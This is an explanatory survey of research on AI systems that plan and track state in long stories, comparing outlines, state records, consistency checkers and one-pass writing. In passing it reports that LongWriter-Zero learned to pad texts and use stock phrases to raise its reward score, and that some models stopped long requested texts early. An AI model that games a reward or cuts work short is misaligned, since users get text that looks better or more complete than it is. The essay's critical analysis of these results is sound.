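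Agents followed longer plans less often. In simulated household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with eight or more. Some of this drop occurs because a plan counts as followed only if the agent carries out every step. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step would complete a five-step plan 33% of the time, but a ten-step plan only 11% of the time. For two of the three models, the rate fell faster than this kind of calculation predicts.

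Even in simple tasks, it is uncertain whether an agent followed its plan. Two people checked the same 100 of an agent's runs on household tasks and agreed on 71, only modestly better than chance. The scoring program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. The plans were made up of simple steps, such as taking a mug from a counter and cleaning it. Deciding whether a chapter "shows Marta's growing distrust of Olsen" would be much harder.

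In the headline result favouring enforcement, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on household tasks rose from 48% with an advisory plan to 92% with an enforced one. The model's full results are less clear-cut.

| How the agent worked | Household tasks solved | Software bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| No plan, best of three attempts as chosen by a judge | 52.6% | 41.0% |
| Plan as advice | 48.0% | 36.0% |
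| Enforced: predefined | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Enforced: sequential | 63.3% | 39.5% |
| Enforced: hierarchical | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Enforced: search | 91.8% | 40.0% |

The 92% comes from search, which made more than three attempts per task on average. Extra attempts explain all of search's advantage on software bugs but only part of it on household tasks, where an agent with no plan reached 52.6% even with three attempts and the same kind of judge.

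The predefined plan most closely matches an author approving an outline and having a program carry it out unchanged. On household tasks, it did only slightly better than advice, and on software bugs it did about the same. The larger gains came from methods that also divided the work, revised the plan or tried several plans, so those gains can't be credited to enforcement alone.

Having a program enforce the order of the work also didn't ensure that agents finished their plans. When fixing software bugs, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 parts, and the agent completed two before it ran out of steps. It finished the whole plan in only 0.5% of tasks, yet this method fixed the most bugs.

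It is easier to enforce the order of the writing steps than the content of the prose. The program in Zierstek's system can make the model plan chapter 3 before writing it, but can't ensure that the chapter includes a planned event, such as the storm sinking the ferry. DOC's controller comes closer by favouring words that fit the outline, but this only makes the text more likely to follow it.

### What low adherence does to steering and audit

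When adherence is low, an editor's change is more likely to reach the prose if it is made at a later planning stage. A detail in the request has to survive the preview, the book plan and the chapter plan. Suppose its chances of surviving these steps are 90%, 60% and 70%, and that the prose then includes it 75% of the time. It would reach the reader in about 28% of books, compared with 75% if the editor added it directly to the chapter plan. These numbers are invented, since a score on a seven-point scale can't be read as a probability, but the pattern holds for any system that loses details at every stage.

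To edit the part of the plan closest to the prose, the editor has to read its longest and most detailed layer and, in a system like Zierstek's, wait for the model to reach each chapter. The layers can also contradict each other. If the editor replaces the storm with a fire in the plan for chapter 3 but not in the book plan, the plan for chapter 4 may still mention storm damage.

When a text doesn't follow its plan closely, an auditor who has approved the plan still knows little about the text. The auditor could find any departures by comparing each chapter with its plan, but that means reading the chapters, which is the work the plan was supposed to save. A program could compare them first and pick out the chapters that differ most.

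A plan that looks good may not lead to a good result. Oota and colleagues had a model rate plans for household tasks from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. The ratings' correlation with success never exceeded 0.18. DeepSeek-V4's sequential plans scored higher than its search plans (2.84 versus 2.53) but succeeded less often (64% versus 91%). These were a model's ratings of short plans, and a human editor may be a better judge of an outline.

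### When departing from the plan is right

Some departures from a plan improve the result. Liu and colleagues found 31 cases in which a model consistently fixed a bug without a plan but consistently failed with the standard one. The plan told the agent to reproduce the bug first. The agent wrote a faulty test, then kept changing its patch without managing to pass it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The models could have seen the solutions in training, so some of these successes may be less impressive than they look. But an agent that realized its test was faulty would still have been right to abandon that part of the plan.

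GPT-5 mini often skipped the same phase on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which seems a reasonable use of time. Agents also lost fidelity points for running a project's existing tests, which is good practice but wasn't in the plan. Liu and colleagues therefore advise against training agents to maximize compliance. They suggest using the score to spot harmful departures from the plan while an agent is working, so that a reminder or a better plan can correct them.

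A novelist would say much the same about an outline. If an editor changes the outline to hide the ledger aboard the ferry but forgets to update chapter 4, the model should not have Piet produce the ledger at the town meeting without explaining how he got it. It could have Marta carry the ledger ashore in chapter 3, which departs from the outline but keeps the plot consistent. That would annoy an editor who wanted the ledger to sink and Olsen to get away with it. The model can't tell from the outline alone whether the editor wanted the ledger saved or lost, so it would do better to ask, or at least to report the change.

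A system can report a change by revising its plan before acting on the change, as the sequential agents did. They completed 100% of their planned steps on household tasks, but a plan that changes along with the work is easy to complete. If a system keeps only the latest version, its plan will always appear to match the text. A reviewer also needs the earlier versions and the reason for each change to distinguish a sensible repair from a rewrite of a plan that someone had approved.

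## Does a running record of the story catch what an outline misses?

A fixed outline can't include details the model makes up while writing, such as Marta's broken wrist in the ferry story. A more detailed outline would miss less, but turning any of its sentences into a scene would still add names, dates and injuries that weren't in the sentence. Unless the system records the injury separately, the model has to find it again in the earlier pages when it writes chapter 4.

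A system can handle new details that arise during writing by revising its outline. NstAgent, which Wan and Chen presented in September 2026, instead freezes the outline and puts those details in a state record that it updates after every chapter.

### How NstAgent keeps its record

NstAgent's outline gives each chapter a title, a description and a target length. To write a chapter, the model receives the user's request, the whole outline and the current record, but none of the earlier prose. It can reread up to three chapters and run up to five searches, each of which returns eight short passages. It can also correct up to three passages in the new chapter or in earlier ones. A program rejects any chapter that misses its target length by more than 20%.

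Once the chapter is final, the model has to update the record. Each character has one entry, which covers location, goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions and physical or emotional condition, and the model replaces the whole entry when something changes. Past events go into a growing list if they may matter later. Each open promise, such as a planted clue or an unanswered question, has a short name, and the model removes it by reporting that name as resolved:

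open promises after a chapter = (open promises before it ∪ new promises) \ resolved promises

One of the test stories shows a promise going through this cycle. The hero, Kaelen, carries a stone that sings whenever it meets another of six chosen heroes. After the second chapter, the model added a promise that the story must show the stone responding to the others. The prompt for the third chapter included this promise, and after writing the chapter, the model marked the promise as resolved. The separate list of past events recorded that the stone had sung for a hero called Nerys, and later for another called Cyra. Those entries stayed in the list, so the prompt for every later chapter included them.

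Wan and Chen gave the same outline to a simpler system that rewrites a summary of the story after each chapter. Here too, the stone sang in the third and fourth chapters. By the ninth, repeated rewriting had changed the singing in the summary to humming and pulsing, and had added a claim that the stone had never sung for Kaelen. The system then wrote in the ninth chapter that the stone was singing for the first time since a much earlier event. The summary was 2,644 words long, so it had plenty of room for the correct fact.

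NstAgent resolved all sixteen promises in this story. Stories of 100,000 words ended with an average of about nine promises still open. A list of open promises is useful to an editor, who would otherwise have to read the whole novel to find its loose ends. It's less reliable as proof that the other promises were kept, because a promise drops off the list as soon as the model reports it as resolved.

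### Counting errors in a very long story

Wan and Chen compared NstAgent with other systems on an adapted version of ConStory-Bench, Li and colleagues' collection of 2,000 story requests. A model judge checks for 19 kinds of error, including changes in a character's appearance, impossible dates and plot threads that vanish, and must quote the conflicting passages. In the original tests, most errors concerned factual details or the timeline, the kind of information a record can hold.

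Li and colleagues measure consistency error density, and they also rank the stories that different models write for the same request by dividing each story's word count by one plus its number of errors. A 9,000-word story with one error scores 4,500, well ahead of an error-free 2,000-word story. Judges miss more errors in long stories, but both methods assume that they notice errors about equally well in short and long ones.

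This is why Wan and Chen count only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words. They tested the method by planting 120 contradictions in finished stories, with up to 101,000 words between the two conflicting statements. The judge reported all of them, but they were blatant, so the result is little evidence of how well it catches subtle ones.

The judge also raised false alarms. When the researchers inserted 24 pairs of statements that agreed with each other, it reported a contradiction of the expected kind for six of them. It also filed each planted contradiction under about four kinds of error on average, so a score of 7 doesn't mean that a reader would find seven separate mistakes.

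### What the record changed

Wan and Chen compared five ways of writing a 10,000-word story, each with two writing models. StoryWriter uses several model agents to plan events and keeps a compressed version of the story so far as it writes. DOME keeps a knowledge graph, a network of facts that each link two things by a relation, such as "Piet – has – ledger". It extracts these facts from each chapter and retrieves the ones that match names in the next part of its outline.

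| Method | Contradictions per 10,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Contradictions per 10,000 words, GPT-5.6 Luna | Cost per story, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 9.3 | 8.0 | $0.02 |
| StoryWriter | 11.8 | 7.7 | $0.07 |
| DOME | 16.8 | 11.4 | $0.76 |
| Rolling summary | 9.2 | 6.7 | $0.19 |
| NstAgent | 6.4 | 6.8 | $0.17 |

DOME's record was the most elaborate after NstAgent's, yet its stories contained the most contradictions. Wan and Chen ran it on only 20 requests, compared with 100 for the others, because of the cost of making about 3,500 model calls per story. They also had to adapt its code, which may have hurt its results. But Li and colleagues, who ran DOME separately, found that 57% of its errors were in factual details, the kind of information its graph stores. Storing a fact evidently doesn't ensure that the program retrieves it for the right chapter or that the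 model uses it.

NstAgent and the rolling summary were effectively tied on GPT-5.6 Luna, the stronger writing model. Wan and Chen suggest that a strong model can keep most of what matters from a 10,000-word story in an ordinary summary. Their results differed more in longer stories.

| Contradictions per 10,000 words | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rolling summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
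| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NstAgent | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, rolling summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, NstAgent | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

In one of the 100,000-word stories, a summary introduced an error in a character's birth year. Dr. Vale says she was born in 1961, but the summary later gave the year as approximately 1963, and near the end of the book the model wrote that she was born on 6 February 1963. In NstAgent's version of the story, she was born in 1969, and each later entry for her gave the same year.

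The gap on GPT-5.6 Luna at 100,000 words is less certain than it looks. Wan and Chen also counted how many of the 19 kinds of error appeared, which avoids counting one mistake several times. By that measure, NstAgent had 4.9 kinds of error and the summary had 5.8, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NstAgent was clearly better by either measure. However, Wan and Chen did not ask people to read the stories, and the judge came from the same family of models as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and may have favoured its prose.

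The record also reduced different kinds of errors in the two models. At 100,000 words, it cut errors in names from 0.75 to 0.19 per 10,000 words on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but left them almost unchanged on GPT-5.6 Luna (0.77 and 0.76). There, the improvement came largely from fewer errors in numbers and in characters' memories. The list of promises reduced abandoned plot threads from 1.18 to 0.85 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only from 1.94 to 1.90 on GPT-5.6 Luna, so listing a promise doesn't ensure that the model will fulfil it.

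These benefits cost little. A 100,000-word story cost $1.39 with the rolling summary and $1.32 with NstAgent, though NstAgent would have cost $2.28 without a discount for text that the model has already processed. The time it takes to read the record is a bigger drawback. The final record for one story of 110,700 words ran to about 18,500 words, which is more than an hour's reading.

### The record or the earlier chapters?

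NstAgent gives the writing model both a record of the story and tools for rereading, searching and correcting earlier chapters. Wan and Chen removed one at a time from the system, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write stories of 20,000 words. The full system's stories had 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 9.4 without the record and 9.8 without the tools. Both reduced versions still did better than the rolling summary, which had 10.9.

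Losing access to the earlier chapters hurt more than losing the record. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there's a good reason to expect it, because the record leaves out whatever the model didn't think worth writing down. When the record was missing, the model partly made up for it by rereading, and its reads and searches rose from 31 to 53 per story.

GPT-5.6 Luna used these tools much less and almost never searched, but on the longer stories it still did better with NstAgent than with a summary. The record may matter more for a model that rarely uses the tools. Wan and Chen could have settled this by repeating the removal test on GPT-5.6 Luna, but they didn't.

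This result is a reason to give anyone checking the story easy access to the prose. An entry in NstAgent's record has a name and a description but no reference to the passage it came from. Adding a chapter number and a short quotation to each entry would make checking much quicker.

### Contradictions that are already in the outline

NstAgent leaves the outline's contents out of its list of past events and never changes the outline, so it depends on the outline being consistent. *FACTTRACK* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) looked for contradictions in the outlines themselves. Each test outline had 39 events in three levels and contained an estimated three to five contradictions. A small model from 2023 wrote these outlines, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

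FactTrack prompts a language model to list what must be true before each event and what is true after it. These facts resemble the preconditions and effects in a formal plan, but they are ordinary sentences, and nobody has to write an action library. FactTrack also records when each fact holds, on a timeline from 0 at the start of the story to 1 at the end.

Each chapter of the ferry story takes up a quarter of that timeline. Suppose the editor hides the ledger aboard the ferry in chapter 2, so it is there from 0.5 onwards. Chapter 4 begins at 0.75 and requires Piet to have the ledger by then, and the program extends this requirement back towards the start of the story. The two facts overlap between 0.5 and 0.75, and a smaller model trained to judge whether two statements conflict should find that they can't both be true. "Marta is at sea" doesn't conflict with her later coming ashore, because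 the newer fact ends the older one.

This could catch the faulty edit from an ordinary outline if the language model infers that Piet needs the ledger in chapter 4. Lyu and colleagues found that splitting events into facts was the weakest step, because ambiguous wording could cause the model to make errors before any comparison.

Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how contradictory pairs of events from 90 outlines were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Pairs that FactTrack found using GPT-4 averaged 3.1, compared with 2.9 for pairs that GPT-4 found by reading the whole outline and 1.6 for random pairs. The timeline may have contributed little to FactTrack's result. Although they describe it as critical, removing it in a separate comparison lowered the average only from 2.39 to 2.36.

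A test on documents from another collection is more useful for judging FactTrack as an audit tool. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini whether each document contradicted itself, the documents it flagged usually did, but it found only 5.6% of the contradictory ones. With FactTrack it found 62.8%, but nearly half of the documents it flagged had no contradiction. That may be a good trade for an editor, who can dismiss a false alarm quickly but has no easy way to find a contradiction the program missed. It would be riskier for a program that rewrites the outline automatically, because it would change many passages that had nothing wrong with them.

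### Checking each scene before it enters the record

NstAgent updates its record after a chapter is finished, so a contradiction can get into both the chapter and the record. *ConWriter* describes a system that checks each scene before updating its record. One part of that record holds what should stay the same throughout the story, such as the rules of its world and the characters' traits. The other part changes after each scene and holds events, relationships, the timeline and unresolved plot threads.

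Before writing a scene, the program sets three kinds of condition. For the town meeting in chapter 4 of the ferry story, these might be:

- **Preconditions:** Piet has the ledger and is at the meeting.
- **Required changes:** Olsen resigns.
- **Forbidden changes:** Marta's broken wrist suddenly heals.

If the record puts the ledger at the bottom of the sea, the program should reject this scene before the model drafts it. If the preconditions hold, the model writes a draft, and the program counts the conditions the draft breaks, along with other errors of fact, character, timeline, common sense and style. The program accepts the scene only if the count is zero. Otherwise the model rewrites the faulty sentences and the program checks again. If the scene still fails after a limited number of attempts, the program leaves it out of both the record and the finished story.

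The program also estimates how uncertain the model was about each sentence, using token probabilities. When those aren't available, it uses the variety of words and the amount of punctuation, which seems a crude substitute. High uncertainty leads to more checking but doesn't count as an error.

These conditions resemble a formal planner's but don't provide the same guarantee. A formal planner looks up whether Piet has the ledger, while ConWriter has to infer this from a paragraph of prose. *ConWriter* doesn't include the prompts for that inference, so it's hard to say how often the check is right.

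The system reduced the measured error density in eight of nine settings. In the ninth, neither version had any errors.

| Minimum length | Writing model | One pass | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| 3,000 words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 3,000 words | GPT-5.4-nano | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 6,000 words | Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
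| 6,000 words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 6,000 words | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 12,000 words | Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 12,000 words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| 12,000 words | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Each figure comes from only 20 stories, written for the first five requests in each of four ConStory-Bench tasks, and some of the improvements are calculated from very few errors. For Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, *ConWriter* reports a 78.76% reduction in error density. The densities work out to a single error in both cases, in a story of about 3,000 words for one-pass writing and about 14,200 words for ConWriter. The whole reduction therefore came from writing a longer story.

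The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 12,000 words is more convincing. The densities there correspond to about 16 errors in the one-pass stories and eight in ConWriter's, which were of similar length.

The checking used between three and thirteen times as many tokens as one-pass writing. It also worked badly with GPT-5. When the program reported many errors, GPT-5 sometimes failed to fix them, or fixed them but fell short of the required length. *ConWriter* therefore reports results for GPT-5 with the system only on 3,000-word stories.

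These densities can't be compared with Wan and Chen's. With the same writing model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DOME scored 0.74 at 12,000 words in *ConWriter* and 16.8 at 10,000 words in Wan and Chen's study. One-pass stories scored 0.66 and 9.3. The researchers may also have run quite different versions of DOME, which made about 32 model calls per story in *ConWriter*'s cost test and 3,501 in Wan and Chen's.

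### A separate auditor with a fact ledger

A separate model can keep the record so that the writing model isn't checking its own work. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for interactive stories, in which a narrator responds to a player's actions. Its test, NCP-Bench, contains 100 stories taken from film synopses. Each story has a fact ledger that records what is true so far, a list of plot steps, and a set of commitments. A commitment might require the hero's capture to come before the escape.

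After each reply from the narrator, an auditor extracts the facts that have changed. It then checks the reply against the ledger, the commitments and the player's action, and checks again if it finds a conflict. A confirmed conflict ends the run. Otherwise the auditor updates the ledger, marking outdated facts as no longer true instead of deleting them, so a reviewer can see when something changed.

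Another model played a difficult player who tries to skip ahead or make impossible claims. GPT-5.2, the best of six narrators, reached 20 turns without a conflict in 42% of runs. The test is strict because a single conflict ends the story. If every turn carried the same risk, that result would mean a conflict in about 4% of turns. Narrators most often failed by contradicting facts in the ledger, which happened in 40% to 68% of runs. In a story based on *Alien*, for example, the ledger put Captain Dallas on the bridge, but the narrator had him standing in a doorway without explaining how he got there.

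The narrator often contradicted the ledger, even though its prompt probably included it. The paper gives two accounts of what the narrator received. The outline of the procedure lists only the conversation so far and the player's latest action, but the more specific description of the prompt adds the current facts and the commitments. If the second account is right, giving a model an accurate list of facts isn't enough to keep its story consistent with them. But Ma and colleagues didn't compare narrators with and without the ledger, so it may still have prevented many other mistakes.

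Ma and colleagues tested a narrator with a memory that compresses earlier events. GPT-4o-mini lasted 30 turns on average with this memory and 22 without it, and the share of runs with a broken commitment fell from 26% to 4%. The share with a factual contradiction barely changed, at 59% and 60%. The narrator ignored or overrode the player's action in 38% of runs, up from 13%, and the researchers think the compression may have lost the details of what players were trying to do. Like the rolling summary, this memory kept the broad plot better than the details.

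Counting only contradictions can lead an editor to prefer the wrong narrator, because a narrator can also avoid contradictions by letting very little happen. GPT-5.2 lasted about twice as many turns as DeepSeek-V3.2 but completed 10% of the plot, compared with DeepSeek's 15%. In the *Iron Man* story, GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns and reached one of the 13 plot steps, while a human narrator reached all 13 in 19 turns without a contradiction.

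### Does anyone check the record against the text?

In NstAgent, the model that writes the story also writes the record, and no program compares the two. Wan and Chen looked for a story in which this did harm and found one about a priest who performed an exorcism. The model named the priest's superior Bishop Armitage in the first chapter but called him Bishop Haldane in the fifth, and it wrote the new name into the record. The name Armitage never appeared again. The judge reported 15 contradictions in this story, compared with six in the version that used a rolling summary.

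Someone who read only the final record would see one bishop with one name and no error. GPT-5.6 Luna could have found the mistake by searching the first chapter, but it almost never searched. The tool for correcting earlier text didn't help either, because the models used it only 0.1 to 2.3 times per story on average.

The same case suggests that a record could help with steering. If a wrong name in the record can spread through the rest of a book, an editor might prevent that by correcting it early. Wan and Chen didn't test this. A proper test would change one entry, keep the outline fixed and have the model regenerate the next chapter. Even if correcting the record worked, it wouldn't fix the chapters already written.

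ConWriter rejects updates to its record that conflict with the story's constraints, but it can still accept a misreading of the prose that conflicts with none of them. If Piet hides the ledger in the prose and the program records that he burned it, the checks may miss the error because either event could be possible at that point in the plot.

Ma and colleagues came closer to an independent check. Experts reviewed the specifications of all 100 stories, including the opening ledgers, commitments and plot steps, and flagged ambiguities in seven. They also reviewed 100 final results for GPT-4o-mini and disputed four, all of which reported a factual conflict. But reviewing final results doesn't check every update to the ledger, and a contradiction could go undetected if the auditor had failed to record the earlier fact.

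Wan and Chen had a judge model compare the record with the text, but only while training a small writing model, Qwen3.5-4B. The judge checked whether recorded events had happened in the new chapter, whether the update had lost facts that still mattered, and whether the story had kept the promises marked as resolved. Its score made up half of the training reward. After 48 training steps, contradictions in 20 test stories fell from 15.6 to 12.1 per 10,000 words. The other half of the reward came from the chapter's consistency and writing quality, so the improvement can't be credited to better records. Wan and Chen don't report the scores for the records, which would have shown how often the records were wrong.

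## What is lost and gained by writing without a visible plan?

Outlines and state records take time to read, and both can be wrong. The alternative is to have a model write the whole text directly from the request. A few years ago this wasn't practical for long texts, because models stopped too early.

### Learning to write long texts in one pass

In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of up to 30,000 words and found that none wrote much more than 2,000. They suspected that the models had rarely seen longer answers in training. To test this, they trained three versions of the same model on example answers of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words. These versions could write up to about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively.

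The models needed longer examples, which the researchers made with a planning program called AgentWrite. The program has GPT-4o list the paragraphs to write, with a main point and a word count for each. GPT-4o then writes them in order, with the request, the plan and all the earlier text in its prompt. This raised GPT-4o's limit to about 20,000 words and barely changed the judged quality, though the texts were sometimes repetitive or included needless summaries.

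Bai and colleagues made 6,000 long texts this way, left out the plans, and trained a small model to go straight from the request to the text. The model, LongWriter, can write 10,000 to 20,000 words in one pass without a visible plan, though the texts it learned from were written with plans.

They also trained a version that writes out the plan first. Both scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Training examples | Length score | Quality score |
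|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers only | 48.1 | 77.1 |
| Ordinary answers and long texts | 78.6 | 82.3 |
| Ordinary answers and long texts with their plans | 80.9 | 81.8 |

Writing out the plan made almost no difference in Bai and colleagues' test. They suggest that the model had already learned to plan internally, but they didn't look for such a latent plan. They also deleted the written plan before scoring the text, so the test can't show whether a person could have used it to steer or check the writing.

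Training on long texts from the web, paired with requests that a model had invented to fit them, failed here, giving a length score of only 44.8. The researchers blame messy web pages and requests that didn't resemble those of real users. Zierstek and colleagues later also worked backwards from existing texts, using novels.

### A plan inside the reasoning

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, replaced the example answers with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same request, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each answer gets three scores:

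- **Length:** An answer within the expected range scores 1. If the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words, an answer of 1,350 words scores 0.5. Answers that are too long also lose points.
- **Writing:** A second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of texts, rates the quality.
- **Format:** A program checks that the answer has the required parts and penalizes repetition.

The program compares each score with those of the other answers to the same request:

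advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers have length scores of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the short answers get −1 and the others get +1. The program does the same for the writing and format scores, then averages the three results so that no single score dominates.

These rewards steer the model during training, but imprecisely. The model learned to open stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning", pad texts with slightly reworded passages, and add impressive but unnecessary words. Extra checks reduced these habits without eliminating them. A user who notices the padding can't fix its cause, because the rewards have already shaped the model.

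LongWriter-Zero is often closer to a planning system than its training method suggests. It is instructed to think before writing, including through "brainstorming, outlining, style selection", and the format score requires one block of reasoning followed by one answer. Before writing a 400-word ghost story, for example, it planned for the narrator to return to an abandoned childhood home to fetch an heirloom, hear a child's laughter, and meet the ghost of a mother who had died giving birth to the narrator. It also chose a rocking chair as the main symbol and divided the plot into four parts.

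All of these events appear in the story, but it also opens with the narrator remembering how the same mother hummed lullabies in that chair. That memory wasn't in the reasoning, which even included a reminder to check for logical inconsistencies. As with Marta's wrist in the ferry story, the model added the faulty detail while writing the prose.

This reasoning counts as an explicit plan if the model uses it to write the story. If the product lets users read and change the reasoning before the writing starts, they can use it like an outline. Otherwise, they have no more control than users of an end-to-end system.

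Wu and colleagues also trained a version that answers directly. On their own test of 100 writing requests, the version that reasons first had an Elo rating of 1,221, compared with 668 for the direct one. A gap that large normally means the higher-rated version wins about 96% of pairwise comparisons. On another test, WritingBench, the two versions nearly tied, scoring 8.12 and 8.04 out of 10.

The researchers had built their writing score from Qwen2.5-72B, the same model that judged the first test. The reasoning version had learned to get a higher score, so the judge may have rated it higher than readers would. People preferred the final LongWriter-Zero to two rival models, but they didn't compare it with the direct version. The reasoning also includes reviewing and weighing alternatives, so even a real gain wouldn't come entirely from the outline. The reasoning grew longer early in training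 and then levelled off, and Wu and colleagues think that drafting whole paragraphs in advance mostly wastes space.

### The same request, five different lengths

Most studies have a model write one text for each request. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran each request five times and measured how much the length varied. Its main measure is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean, so 0% means every run had the same length.

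One task asked for a story in 100 sections, with a target of about 20,000 words.

| Model | Mean length in words | Variation | Mean number of sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 8.6% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 2.2% | 21 |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% | 45 |

Low variation in length isn't always a good sign. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output varied least because it stopped after two sections every time. LongWriter wrote far more, but its output length had a standard deviation of 2,866 words, and many of its runs ended early or got stuck in repetition. Other models skipped from an early section to the last one, or stopped with a polite remark hoping the sections were helpful.

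These models are old, and the GPT-5 stories that Li and colleagues tested averaged about 9,000 words. But the result shows why anyone testing an edit on a one-pass system should also rerun the unchanged request, since a story can come out 2,000 words shorter for reasons unrelated to the edit.

He and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the model. Their program tracks the length of each section. Once a section reaches its target, the program waits for the end of a sentence or paragraph, then makes the next section's heading much more likely. If neither comes within about 100 tokens, it inserts the heading anyway. It also prevents the model from ending the text before the last section. With this program, a small Qwen model's outputs averaged 15,651 words, with a variation of 14%.

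The program's plan is only a list of numbered headings with a target length for each. Like the program in Zierstek's system, it controls the order of the text but not the content, which was hard to control at this scale. When a request for 500 sections gave 100 of them a special requirement, such as including a keyword, no model met the requirement in more than 40 of those 100.

A plan doesn't always help with length either. *Plan-and-Write* (2025), a prompting method that shares its name with the 2019 storyline system, tells a model to plan and count words as it writes. In the paper's tests, this helped with summaries, but five of six models came closer to the requested length for stories without it. In one case the average error rose from 20% to 84%, though a few extreme failures probably caused much of the increase.

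### One call or one section at a time?

*LongEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared direct and plan-based writing on 50 scientific papers. A model first summarized each section of a paper in four or five sentences, and these summaries became the plan. Nine different models then tried to recreate the papers. In the direct version, the model received all the summaries and wrote the whole paper at once. In the plan-based version, it wrote one section at a time, using that section's summary and the text written so far.

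Both versions therefore had a plan. The experiment tests whether dividing the writing into sections helps, and it provides little evidence about writing without an outline.

The plan-based version scored much higher overall, but most of the gain came from length. GPT-4o's overall score rose from 61 to 82, while its length score rose from 21 to 93. Its score for following the content of the plan rose only from 82 to 87, and all nine models gained between zero and six points on that measure.

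The third part of the overall score, redundancy, is hard to interpret. *LongEval* describes the direct texts as highly redundant, which suggests that a high score is bad, but a high redundancy score raises the overall score. GPT-4o scored 82 for redundancy with direct writing and 66 with the plan-based method. If a high score is good, GPT-4o's direct texts were less repetitive than its plan-based ones and would have had a higher overall score if length were excluded.

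Newer models can write much longer texts in one call, so the main advantage that *LongEval* found has probably shrunk. The small gain in following the plan is more likely to last, because a model that writes one section at a time has the relevant instructions close at hand.

### Better outlines, but not clearly better texts

Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, compared seven ways of writing with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Four start with an outline. The other three are a single call, a single call with an instruction to think step by step, and a draft that the model revises twice.

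In the main comparison, the outline-based methods got the best outline scores. SuperWriter, which sets a word count for each paragraph, scored 4.36 out of 5, and the single call scored 2.76. Song scored the finished texts out of 10 with two sets of questions, HANNA and WriteJudge, and the methods' scores were much closer.

| Method | Makes an outline? | HANNA | WriteJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperWriter | Yes | 6.50 | 6.61 |
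| Single call | No | 6.07 | 6.70 |
| Single call, step by step | No | 5.93 | 6.17 |
| StoryWriter | Yes | 5.74 | 6.19 |
| CogWriter | Yes | 5.69 | 6.00 |
| DOME | Yes | 5.57 | 6.08 |
| Draft and revise | No | 5.50 | 6.06 |

The single call came first on one measure and second on the other, ahead of three of the four outline-based methods on both. It also beat SuperWriter on both measures when the task was to write a whole book, where a plan should help most.

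The evidence for this is weak. Each figure in the table averages nine texts, and the whole-book scores average only three. WriteJudge scores for single-call texts varied by about 1.4 points, so a lead of 0.09 is too small to be meaningful. DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote and judged all the texts. The single-call whole-book texts were also only about half as long as SuperWriter's, which gave them fewer opportunities for mistakes.

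Song also tested modified versions of the methods, with SuperWriter's revision stage and CogWriter's constraint tracking switched off and StoryWriter's writing agent missing. These systems normally start from a short request, but here each method extracted an outline from an existing text and wrote a new text from that. A single call has no outline stage, so it isn't clear what the judge was scoring as its "outline".

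Even the finding about better outlines is weakly supported. The main comparison uses three to six cases per task type. In a larger set of about 89 cases, scored out of 10, SuperWriter led the single call by only 0.3 or 0.4 points, and CogWriter fell from second place to below the single call.

Song found that outline quality and text quality were only moderately correlated, at 0.43 to 0.58. Song reports about 89 cases for these correlations, but only six source texts had finished versions to score. Still, the finding is consistent with Oota's agents, whose plans could look good without leading to good results. Someone choosing a writing system should compare finished texts, because a judge's rating of the outlines could be misleading.

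### The argument over outlines

People who prefer end-to-end writing can point to details that disappear between planning stages. In Zierstek's system, much of the request was lost before the model wrote any prose. AgentWrite, however, shows the model the original request along with the plan, so a detail the plan omits can still reach the text.

Writing without a visible plan is also cheaper. Wan and Chen paid about two cents for a one-pass story of 10,000 words and 17 cents for one by NstAgent. Gu and colleagues' system, PLOTTER, plans a script as a network of events. It makes 171 model calls, takes almost 14 minutes and costs $1.68 to produce a script of similar length. The difference matters to a company generating thousands of scripts, but for someone who intends to read the result, the money is trivial compared with their time.

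Direct writing can take multiple calls. In *ConWriter*'s cost test, "direct" stories of about 16,000 words took an average of 10 to 27 calls, depending on the setting.

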